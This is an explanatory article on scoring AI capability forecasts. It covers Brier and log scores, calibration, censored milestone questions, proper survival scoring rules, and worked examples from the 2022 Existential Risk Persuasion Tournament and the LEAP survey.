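# How to score forecasts of AI capabilities when few questions have resolved and outcomes can be steered

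## What is being scored, and why AI milestones are hard to score

AI capability forecasting assigns probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Forecasts come from prize tournaments, surveys of researchers, individuals who publish their own, and open platforms where thousands of people post predictions. A typical forecast gives the probability that some AI system will score above 80% on a named mathematics test by the end of a named year. Scoring a forecast means comparing that probability with what happened.

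From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament that tracked every participant's accuracy. The records showed which people and methods did substantially better than the baselines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls for the same tracking on AI milestones six to 24 months away. It argues that anyone deciding how far to trust machine learning researchers, practised forecasters or prediction markets about the distant future should first find out which of them predicts the near future best.

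### Questions and resolutions

In forecasting, a question is a dated, checkable statement about the future to which a forecaster gives a probability. Some questions ask for a whole distribution instead, such as what the best score will be or in which year something will first happen. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 a group of experienced forecasters put the arrival of an "advanced AI" able to pass four listed tests at 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. Read as a single distribution, that is a 5% chance by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 95% by 2120. A distribution therefore contains a yes/no forecast for every date or score that could be used as a cutoff.

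Resolution is the ruling on what happened, made under rules fixed in advance. Different rules can produce very different results, as they did for MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on it, and in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) he put the record on 30 June 2023 at 69.6%. A reader soon pointed to a score of 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Someone involved in designing the questions replied that they were meant to exclude calculators, because a machine that can try a thousand candidate answers is no longer solving the problem. Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a question on the same test with a later deadline, resolved at 94.8%. A forecast of 75% for "the MATH score" is too high if the answer is 69.6%, too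 low if it is 84.3%, and far too low if it is 94.8%.

### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration measures how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events they gave a 30% chance happened, and the same holds for every other probability they used.

A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve yes. Someone who knows only that base rate and answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but gives no indication of which milestones to expect. A second forecaster gives 90% to 20 of the questions, of which 18 resolve yes, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 resolve yes. This forecaster is also calibrated (18 of 20 is 90%, and 12 of 80 is 15%), and the forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. This second property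 is called informativeness, and it can exist without calibration. A third forecaster who sorted the questions into the same two groups but gave them probabilities of 50% and 2% would be just as informative, but poorly calibrated.

### Two scores

A score turns a probability and an outcome into one number, and the two in common use reward calibration and informativeness together. Write *p* for the probability given to "yes", and *y* for the outcome: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared gap between them:

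Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 30% to an event that then happened scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the event had not happened, the score would have been (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

Log score = ln *p* if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A 30% forecast scores ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the event happens and ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it does not. The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

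The Brier and log scores differ most on events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. Suppose one person gave 2% and another 0.2% to something that happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.996, but their log scores are −3.9 and −6.2. A forecaster who had said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity. This difference matters for AI milestones because several of the best-known forecasts gave small probabilities to events that then happened.

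A scorer averages the scores over a set of questions. In the example of 100 questions, the base-rate forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.21 and the informative one 0.12, though both are perfectly calibrated. Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, uses 0.25 as its benchmark for ignorance, because a forecaster who always says 50% gets exactly that score whatever happens. This benchmark is easy to beat, since the base-rate forecaster does so without knowing anything about any particular question.

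An average score also depends on how hard the questions were. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. If the event has a 5% chance, the best possible forecast scores less than 0.05 on average. Scores from different question sets are therefore a poor guide to who forecasts better, and a fair comparison requires both forecasters to answer the same questions.

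### Four results from a 2022 tournament

Such a comparison exists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose questions included several on near-term AI progress. It recruited superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run predictions in earlier tournaments, and domain experts, people who specialise in the subject of the question. Four of the AI results concern these tests:

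- MATH, the contest problems described above.
- MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to postgraduate level, across many subjects.
- QuALITY, a reading test of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students, where the question was when an AI would first win gold.

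AI systems did better on all four than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI later achieved.

| Result later achieved on | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad (gold, July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |

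The domain experts gave the higher figure in every row, and all four results happened. This seems to show that the experts understood AI progress better.

Scorers should know that analysts took these percentages from forecasters' distributions after the results were in. For MATH and MMLU, as Steinhardt's review shows, the organisers collected distributions for the best score in 2024, while for the Olympiad they collected forecasts of a year. The institute's summary does not explain how the percentages were calculated, or whether a group's figure is a median or an average. The method could matter a good deal for the smallest percentages. On the "advanced AI" question, forecasters gave only a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the Olympiad question worked the same way, 2.3% lies outside the range that a typical forecaster stated, and its exact size depends on how the analysts extended the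 curve.

A more serious problem is that, on the natural reading of "the result achieved", every row resolves yes by construction. The phrase would mean a score at least as high as the one AI reached, or a gold medal at least as early, so AI's actual result sets the threshold. Somebody who had wildly overestimated progress would have figures near 100% and look like the best forecaster. A calibrated forecaster's figures would spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many such questions. Eight figures below 50% are therefore evidence that both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters' lower figures are evidence that they underestimated it more. The figures are weaker evidence about which group forecast better. A yes/no question with its threshold fixed in 2022 would not have this bias, and the four rows can stand in for such questions only as an illustration.

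### Four difficulties

Suppose, though, that all four thresholds had been fixed in 2022. The verdict for the experts would still face four difficulties.

Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the table has only four questions. Even much larger sets are noisy. Metaculus's crowd had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved AI questions. When Metaculus simulated the outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, nearly a quarter of the runs gave a worse score from luck alone. In the table, luck is easiest to see in the Olympiad row. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had only one hard problem, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). With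 a second hard problem, AI might have missed gold that summer, in which case the superforecasters' 2.3% would have been the better forecast on a question about gold by July 2025.

The tournament's next wave of questions resolves in 2030, and others resolve in 2050 and 2100. The questions that resolve early are not a fair sample of the whole. A question about when an event will happen resolves early only if the event comes early, which favours the group that expected fast progress. Until the event happens, the question is "censored" in statistical terms, meaning the scorer knows only that the date lies in the future. If the first AI gold had come in 2031, a scorer who counted only resolved questions in 2025 would have left that question out and given the superforecasters no credit for their caution. Their larger disagreements with the experts have not yet been resolved. One of the 2030 questions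 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists; superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A "no" would count only slightly in the superforecasters' favour, since the experts themselves gave "no" a 91% chance.

Shared causes further reduce the number of independent results in the table. By mid-2023, GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, held the records on both MATH and MMLU, with extra training on mathematics for the MATH record. A single advance can also change a forecast substantially. In July 2022, Google's Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. According to Steinhardt, the superforecasters failed to predict Minerva and, in the first stage of the tournament, gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% by 2024. The experts did better at that stage, perhaps simply because they had heard of Minerva's result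 in time. If scores on all four tests rose because language models were improving faster than most people thought, then the experts were right about one thing, which is counted four times in the table. Four wins would be decent evidence of better judgement if the rows were independent, but hardly better evidence than one win if they all moved together.

Finally, some of the people with a stake in an AI milestone can affect whether it happens, or whether anyone finds out. Steinhardt's questions resolved to the highest credible claim, so unpublished results did not count. He knew of several techniques that would probably have raised the MMLU record, but nobody had documented them on that test. On MATH, the team that set the 2023 record also had a method that scored about ten points higher, but the rules excluded it because of its training data, so the choice of data changed the official outcome.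 An AI company can also assign staff and computing power to a contest it wants to win, or withhold a strong result until a product is ready. Part of the gap between 2.3% and 8.6% in the Olympiad row might therefore reflect what each group knew about the companies' plans. Forecasters should allow for such plans, so this does not excuse a bad forecast, but a scorer who wants to compare how well the groups understand the technology would partly be measuring their knowledge of those plans instead. Inside knowledge can distort the comparison even when nobody influences the outcome. One participant in the tournament stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. If a few people with that knowledge had answered, their group's figure in the MMLU row would have risen without any forecasting skill.

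## Fixing the question set and the scoring date

A scorer who decides which forecasts to count after seeing the outcomes can make almost any forecaster look good or bad, usually without meaning to. The easiest way is to count only the questions that have already resolved.

At the start of 2024, a hypothetical forecaster, Ana, gives each of ten AI milestones a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 70% chance by the end of 2030, spreading the probability evenly over the years. Three happen by the end of 2026, exactly as many as she expected, and the other seven may still happen. If a scorer looks only at those three, Ana seems badly underconfident, because she gave each a 30% chance and all of them happened. Her dates also seem too late, because her median for every milestone was the end of 2028, but any milestone that happens by the end of 2026 must come at least two years before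 that median.

A second forecaster, Ben, gave each milestone 90% by the end of 2026. Here are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| | Three resolved milestones | All ten, at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (30%) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Ben (90%) | 0.01 | 0.57 |

Ben wins easily on the resolved milestones and loses just as clearly on the full list. A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p*, and the scorer counts each "yes" outcome *w* times as heavily as each "no". The report *q* that gets the best expected score is then

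*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

and this holds for both the Brier score and the log score. With equal weights, *q* equals *p*, and honesty pays. If "yes" outcomes count double, someone who believes 30% does best by reporting 46%. Counting only the milestones that have happened gives "no" outcomes no weight at all, and the best report becomes 100% for everything.

The remedy is to pick a date and score every question at it, using the probability each forecaster gave to the event happening by then. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, did this for 32 narrow tasks on which the research group AI Impacts had surveyed machine learning researchers. Levermore judged that ten had happened, while the researchers' median forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19, only a little better than the 0.21 from giving every task a probability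 of 31%, the share that happened. The full set shows no general tendency to expect progress too late. Scoring only the ten tasks that had happened would have suggested one, because Levermore's estimates put their average probability below 60% even if they were the ten the researchers thought most likely.

### What to settle before the outcomes

The record should start with the full list of questions, every forecaster's answers, and the date of each answer. The date matters because AI news can quickly change a forecast. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came 41st of 413 participants, but 8th among the 138 who answered before OpenAI's o3 model appeared, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes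 a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, the organisation that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, double the level at the survey's launch, so anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen it first.

Scorers also need a rule for blank answers. Every question in the AI Futures Project's 2026 survey is optional, so a participant who skips the hard ones can get a better average score than one who attempts them. A scorer can fill each blank with the group's median forecast, so that skipping a question neither helps nor hurts a participant relative to the group.

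Each question also needs a named source for its resolution, a fallback in case that source disappears, and a person to rule on doubtful cases. Levermore worked with a survey that asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can check that for tasks no lab has tried, so Levermore counted only publicly disclosed achievements and gave a 90% interval of seven to 15 for the number of tasks achieved. That much uncertainty could easily change which of two forecasters scores better. In the 2025 survey, Eli Lifland made the rulings and chose the scoring method. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, which meant he could gain no public credit from a generous ruling, though a resolver who makes no forecasts has even less at stake. Written rules also make it easier to notice when an interested party tries to change the terms later.

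The scoring date should be the same for every question where possible. One way to avoid unresolved questions on that date is to ask what level a measure will reach by a fixed date, rather than when it will reach a given level. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes how the 2025 survey did this for five benchmarks related to AI research, so each one had a result at the end of the year. If questions have different horizons, an early leaderboard mostly measures short-range forecasting. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism of ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasting accuracy, because only a fraction of its questions have resolved and those lean towards the shortest horizons.

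Weighting questions does not harm honest forecasters if the scorer fixes the weights in advance. The formula above shows the damage if the scorer later gives extra weight to "major breakthroughs", since only events that happened can be breakthroughs. Equal weight for every question is the natural default, but questions about four cutoffs on the same test share a cause and might reasonably count as one question. ForecastBench averages scores within two categories of question and weights the two averages equally. If 90 questions have resolved in one category and ten in the other, each of the ten counts nine times as much as each of the 90, and one lucky forecast among the ten can change the ranking.

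The last rule covers annulment, which means removing a question from the record without a ruling. Annulment is safe if the reason for it is unrelated to the outcome. With AI benchmarks the two are often related, because a test's owners may retire it once models do too well on it. Suppose 20 questions each have a 50% chance of resolving yes, ten are on course to do so, and the owners retire the tests behind five of those ten early. The remaining record has five yeses in 15, so a forecaster who correctly said 50% looks too optimistic. The scorer should write down the permitted grounds for annulment beforehand, and can then compute the final scores twice, once with every annulled question counted as yes and once with every one counted as no. If the same forecaster leads both times, and would also lead under any mix of yes and no rulings, the annulments did not decide the result. With two forecasters,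 the scorer can check this by giving each annulled question whichever ruling hurts the leader more and seeing whether the leader stays ahead.

### Scoring a milestone that has not happened

Turning every question into "did it happen by the scoring date?" throws away some of what Ana said. She also spread her probability over particular years, and someone who puts most of it on the right month deserves more credit than someone who says only "by 2026". Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem, since some patients are still alive when a study ends and nobody knows how long they will live. Their solution extends the log score to cover both cases:

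Score = ln *f*(*t*) if the event happened at time *t*, on or before the scoring date

Score = ln *S*(*c*) if it had not happened by the scoring date *c*

Here *f*(*t*) is the forecaster's density at time *t*, meaning the probability they assigned per unit of time around that moment, and *S*(*c*) is the probability they gave to "not yet" at the scoring date. Ana's 30% over three years is a density of 0.1 per year, and Ben's 90%, if he also spread it evenly, is 0.3 per year. With three events and seven cases of "not yet", their scores are as follows, and closer to zero is better in this example:

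| | Each milestone that happened | Each "not yet" | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.7 = −0.36 | −0.94 |
| Ben | ln 0.3 = −1.20 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | −1.97 |

Ben gains 1.10 on each event and loses 1.95 on each milestone that is still open. A density above 1 gives a positive score, so the absolute scores depend on the unit of time. Densities per month are a twelfth as large as densities per year, so switching from years to months lowers both forecasters' scores by 2.48 for each event. The gap between them stays the same in any unit. Many scorers will find it simpler to divide the calendar into quarters and take the log of the probability a forecaster gave to the quarter in which the event happened.

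Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, give a short proof that this rule is proper. Suppose the true chance that the event happens by the scoring date is *F*(*c*). They show that a forecaster whose distribution differs from the true one loses, on average,

KL(whether) + *F*(*c*) × KL(when)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log score that a forecaster gives up by using one distribution when another is true. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The first term compares the forecaster's probability that the event happens by the scoring date with the true one. The second compares the timing, given that it does happen by then. Since neither term can fall below zero, nobody can expect to beat the true distribution. If Ana's probabilities are the true ones, Ben's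 timing within the three years is perfect and his whole loss comes from the first term:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03

That is exactly the gap between their averages in the table, because the milestones happened in the proportion Ana expected.

The proof requires independent censoring, which means that when the scorer stops watching a question must give no information about when the event will happen, beyond what everyone knew at the start. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, point out that a date fixed by design meets this condition automatically. A scorer who publishes a review the week after a run of breakthroughs violates it, because the events determined the date. Treating the retired benchmarks above as "not yet" on the day they closed also violates it, because the tests close just as the milestone comes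 within reach. Jonkers and colleagues warn that scorers generally cannot tell from the observed data alone how large the distortion is, so they cannot reliably correct for it afterwards.

Even with a fixed date, the score doesn't measure a forecaster's predictions for later years. Suppose Carla copied Ana's probabilities up to the end of 2026 but thought the milestones would probably never happen after that, and gave them only a 35% chance by 2030. She and Ana get identical scores in 2026 under this rule, and the outcomes so far cannot show which of them is right about the later years. A good score in 2026 may still be a reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2030, but only as evidence of their general skill.

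### Scores that reward the wrong forecast

Several other scores for unfinished questions look reasonable but are not proper. One is the survival-CRPS, an adaptation of the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors in the cumulative probability over time. If *F*(*s*) is the forecaster's probability that the event happens by time *s*, the penalty for an open question is the total of *F*(*s*)² up to the scoring date. For an event at time *t*, the penalty is the total of *F*(*s*)² up to *t* plus the total of (1 − *F*(*s*))² from *t* to infinity.

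Rindt and colleagues noticed that with a fixed scoring date, forecasters get the best (lowest) value of this score by claiming the event is certain to happen by that date. Suppose Dan copies Ana's probabilities but moves the 70% she placed after 2026 onto the last moment of 2026. On the seven open milestones, he gets the same penalty as she does. On each of the three that happened, he avoids the penalty for probability placed after 2026, which adds at least 1.05 to Ana's score for the years 2027 to 2030 alone. So Dan beats Ana even if her probabilities are exactly right. Under the log rule, he would score minus infinity on each open milestone because he gave "not yet" zero probability. In a simulated example by Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution had a survival-CRPS of 3.88 and a false one had 1.65. Jonkers and colleagues fix the survival-CRPS by ending the second total at the scoring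 date, which removes Dan's advantage.

Concordance, another popular measure in medicine, depends only on the order of events. It is high when the events that the forecaster thought more likely to come early did come earlier. A forecaster who puts ten milestones in the right order but dates every one a decade late gets a perfect score. Rindt and colleagues also built a false distribution that scored 0.75 on a version of concordance, while the true distribution scored 0.54.

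The Brier score has a subtler problem when some outcomes are missing. In medical studies, patients drop out at different times, so statisticians reweight those who remain to make up for the missing ones. Rindt and colleagues show that a false forecast can then score better than the true one if drop-out times depend on the patients' characteristics and the weights ignore this. An AI scorer would have the same problem if, say, robotics questions closed earlier than mathematics questions. If all questions share one scoring date, no outcomes are missing, and the ordinary Brier score for whether each event happens by that date needs no weights.

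Using a forecaster's own distribution to fill in unobserved outcomes is also risky. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores from *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023), computing the weights from the forecast under evaluation. In one of their four simulated settings, two Brier scores of this kind ranked the true distribution last of five. The true distribution ranked first every time when they used it to compute the weights, but someone scoring AI forecasts does not have it.

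### What the wording allows

A scorer can apply the log rule only if forecasters gave whole distributions, or at least a probability for the scoring date. Many AI surveys collect less. A lone median can be scored by its distance from the outcome, and Jonkers and colleagues extend this to open questions by treating any forecast or outcome later than the scoring date as if it fell on that date. If a milestone happened in mid-2025, Ana's median of 2028 counts as the end of 2026, so her error is a year and a half. If the milestone is still open, her error is zero. A median of 2060 would get the same error in both cases, so a scorer learns very little from medians far in the future for a long time.

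A 90% interval supplies two percentiles, the 5th and the 95th, and a scorer can penalise errors in each. If a forecaster gives the date *q* as the percentile α and the event happens at *t*, the penalty is α(*t* − *q*) when the event comes later than *q* and (1 − α)(*q* − *t*) when it comes earlier. At the median, the penalty is half the distance between *q* and *t*. A forecaster could easily exploit a score that only counts how many intervals contain the outcome, by answering nine questions with "between now and never" and the tenth with a single day that is almost certainly wrong. About 90% of the intervals would then contain the outcome, as 90% intervals should.

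Surveys that ask for only a few percentiles also need a rule for assigning probabilities to the dates in between. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved, and Levermore checked the outcomes 5.5 years after the survey. If the 10% year was three years out and the 50% year ten years out, Levermore rounded down to 10%, while a straight line between the two points gives 24%. If the task had been achieved by then, its Brier score would be 0.81 at 10% and 0.57 at 24%, a larger gap than the one between most forecasters. Levermore acknowledges that this rule made the researchers look more cautious than they were.

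Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. When researchers were asked how long it would take for AI to have an even chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was ten years, but the median probability given for it happening within ten years was 27.5%. A scorer could defend either 50% or 27.5% as "the researchers' forecast", so the scorer has to choose one before the ten years are up.

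### The scenario question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A question's wording can also produce a forecast that can be scored but does not measure the belief people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. The survey for the first results, published in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at that point. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

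Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, objected that respondents had never given a probability. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set out how far apart the possible readings are. Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid, and with 20% probability if it is not. She also expects about 85% of members to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second. On figures like these, close to titotal's own, the same expert has four different correct answers:

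| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance of rapid progress? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share will choose "rapid"? (scored by squared error) | 35% |
| What share will choose "rapid"? (scored by absolute error) | 20% |

The last two differ because they minimize different errors. Expected squared error is smallest at the average of her two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, while expected absolute error is smallest at the median, which here is the likelier share. LEAP uses squared error. The respondents probably did not all work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The researchers had already excluded another question, on students' use of AI, because so many people misread it.

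The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, and a panel vote gives the scorer something definite to check. They also argued that the panel's collective judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's, and that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. The last point seems fair, since this was one question of 18. The argument for a checkable vote is good too, but it supports asking about the vote as well as asking for the probability directly, which is what titotal recommends. A scorer who has only the vote forecast cannot tell an expert who doubts that progress will be rapid from one who doubts that the panel will recognise it. In 2030 the scorer will be able to say who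 predicted the vote well, but some of the people scored will have thought they were giving a probability.

By spring 2026 the institute was asking a similar question in a clearer format. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then for the year this would happen if it does. The first part is an ordinary probability, although the panel's vote still decides the outcome. The median expert gave 80%, with a median year of 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens. A scorer has to multiply the two parts together. Someone with exactly those answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median is in the late 2050s, not 2050.

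## Choosing a score and comparing two forecasters

Two reasonable scores can rank the same forecasters differently, so the scorer should choose one before the outcomes are known. The scorer also needs to know how many questions it takes to show a meaningful difference between two forecasters, which for AI milestones is usually more than anyone has.

### Why the Brier and log scores reward honesty

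Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The Brier score will be (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The reported probability affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting honestly.

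The expected log score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope as *q* changes is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at *q* = *p*. A forecaster who reports something else gives up, on average,

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again.

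Many natural scores fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, rather than its square. Someone who believes *p* and reports *q* then has an expected penalty of *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is below 50%, this is lowest at *q* = 0, so someone who believes 30% does best by reporting 0%.

The Brier formula is also useful if *p* stands for the true probability instead of the forecaster's belief. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, splits it into randomness that nobody can remove, which is the same for every contestant, and the contestant's own squared error in estimating the probabilities. If two people answer the same questions, the randomness cancels, so the difference between their scores estimates the difference between their squared errors.

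### Small probabilities

Here are the average scores for the four results from the 2022 tournament:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mean log score (closer to zero is better) | −2.60 | −1.55 |

The experts lead on both scores because they gave the higher probability in every row. The Olympiad row, where the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%, accounts for 13% of their lead on the Brier score and 32% on the log score. Its share is larger on the log score because the lead there depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and 8.6% is almost four times 2.3%.

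The 2.3% may depend on how analysts extended a curve. If another curve had produced 1%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that row would have changed from 0.95 to 0.98, and their log score from −3.8 to −4.6. The Brier score is therefore safer for probabilities that someone else has read off a fitted curve.

The case for the log score is stronger when forecasters stated the small probabilities themselves. Suppose the true chance of a dangerous capability appearing this year is 2%, and a forecaster says 0.2%. The expected Brier penalty for this error is 0.0003, the same as for saying 51.8% when the true chance is 50%. Anyone preparing for the capability would regard the tenfold error as far worse. Under the log score, its expected penalty is 0.028, more than 40 times the penalty for the error at 50%.

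On a large set of similar questions, the Brier and log scores disagree less than this suggests. If one forecaster gives 2% to every milestone on a long list and another gives 0.2%, the first gets the better Brier score when more than 1.1% of the milestones happen, and the better log score when more than 0.78% happen. The two scores rank the forecasters differently only when the share that happens is between those figures. In practice, most disagreements come from mixing long shots with ordinary questions, because a single surprise can then decide who gets the better log score while hardly affecting the Brier score.

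A forecaster can't recover from a log score of minus infinity, so many scorers set a floor, for example by treating anything below 1% as 1%. This doesn't reward dishonesty, because someone who believes 0.2% can't expect a better score by reporting something else. But it scores forecasts of 1% and 0.2% the same, and the scorer must announce it beforehand.

Two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which one person says 90% and another 51%. The 51% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 90% forecast has the better expected spherical score, which is also proper. Someone who computes several scores before deciding which to emphasize can therefore choose which forecaster comes out ahead.

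### Scores for benchmark levels

Many AI questions ask for a number, such as the best score on a test at the end of the year. If forecasters gave percentiles, the penalty from the last section also works here, and it is proper. Slightly raising the value stated for percentile α increases the penalty at a rate of 1 − α if the result falls below that value, and reduces it at a rate of α if the result falls above. In expectation, these effects balance when the forecaster thinks the chance of a result below the value is exactly α, so reporting that value minimizes the expected penalty.

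For a 90% interval, adding the penalties for the 5th and 95th percentiles and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score:

Interval score = width + 20 × (distance by which the result falls outside)

Lower scores are better. Widening an interval adds to the score whatever the outcome, but it makes the second term, the penalty for an outcome outside the interval, less likely to apply. For intervals with a different coverage probability, the multiplier in that term is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval.

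If forecasters gave a whole distribution, the scorer can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, without the changes that unfinished questions required in the last section. It adds up the Brier scores of the yes/no forecasts at every cutoff *x*:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[result ≤ *x*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability given to a result at or below *x*, and the square bracket equals 1 if the result is at or below *x*, and 0 otherwise. Reporting honest probabilities gives the best expected Brier score at every cutoff, so it also gives the best expected total. The CRPS is in the units of the question, and if a forecaster gives a single number, it is the distance between that number and the result.

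Suppose the best score on a test turns out to be 70, and three forecasters had each spread their probability evenly over a range:

| Forecast | Interval score | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 80 | 36 | 5.8 | −3.7 |
| 40 to 60 | 238 | 16.7 | minus infinity |
| 65 to 75 | 9 | 0.8 | −2.3 |

All three scores rank the three forecasters the same way. But the log rule would give minus infinity both to the forecaster who said 40 to 60 and to a fourth who said 10 to 30. Their CRPS would be 16.7 and 46.7 respectively, where lower is better. The CRPS gives credit for coming close, which most users of a benchmark forecast would want.

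The CRPS depends on the scale of measurement. If AI systems can complete six-hour tasks at the end of the year, a forecast of three hours misses by three and a forecast of twelve misses by six, though each is wrong by a factor of two. For quantities that grow by doubling, the scorer should first take logarithms of the forecasts and results. Otherwise the CRPS penalizes overestimates more than underestimates of the same proportion, and questions with large values dominate the average. Changing the scale does not affect the difference between two forecasters' log scores.

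The log score can be gamed on numeric questions. Metaculus found that some makers of forecasting bots had noticed that certain questions, such as those about monthly aircraft deliveries, could only have whole-number answers. Their bots put all their probability on thin spikes at the whole numbers, which raised the density there, and therefore the score, without predicting the answer any better. People entering forecasts by hand could not easily do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions into lists of separate outcomes. Questions about benchmark scores need the same care, because a test with 50 equally weighted problems can only produce scores in steps of two percentage points. The trick barely affects the CRPS, because thin spikes hardly change the cumulative probabilities.

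### Baselines

An average Brier score of 0.19 means little without a baseline, which is a forecast that anyone could produce for the same questions by following a fixed rule.

For yes/no questions the usual baseline is the base rate. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, start from a standard result that splits the Brier score into three parts:

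Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of someone who gives every question the base rate. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, and it corresponds to informativeness in the first section. In that section's example, 30 of 100 questions resolved yes, so uncertainty is 0.21. The forecaster who used 90% and 15% scores 0.21 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.12. The one who sorted the questions equally well but said 50% and 2% scores 0.21 + 0.046 − 0.09 = 0.166, which still beats the base rate despite poor calibration.

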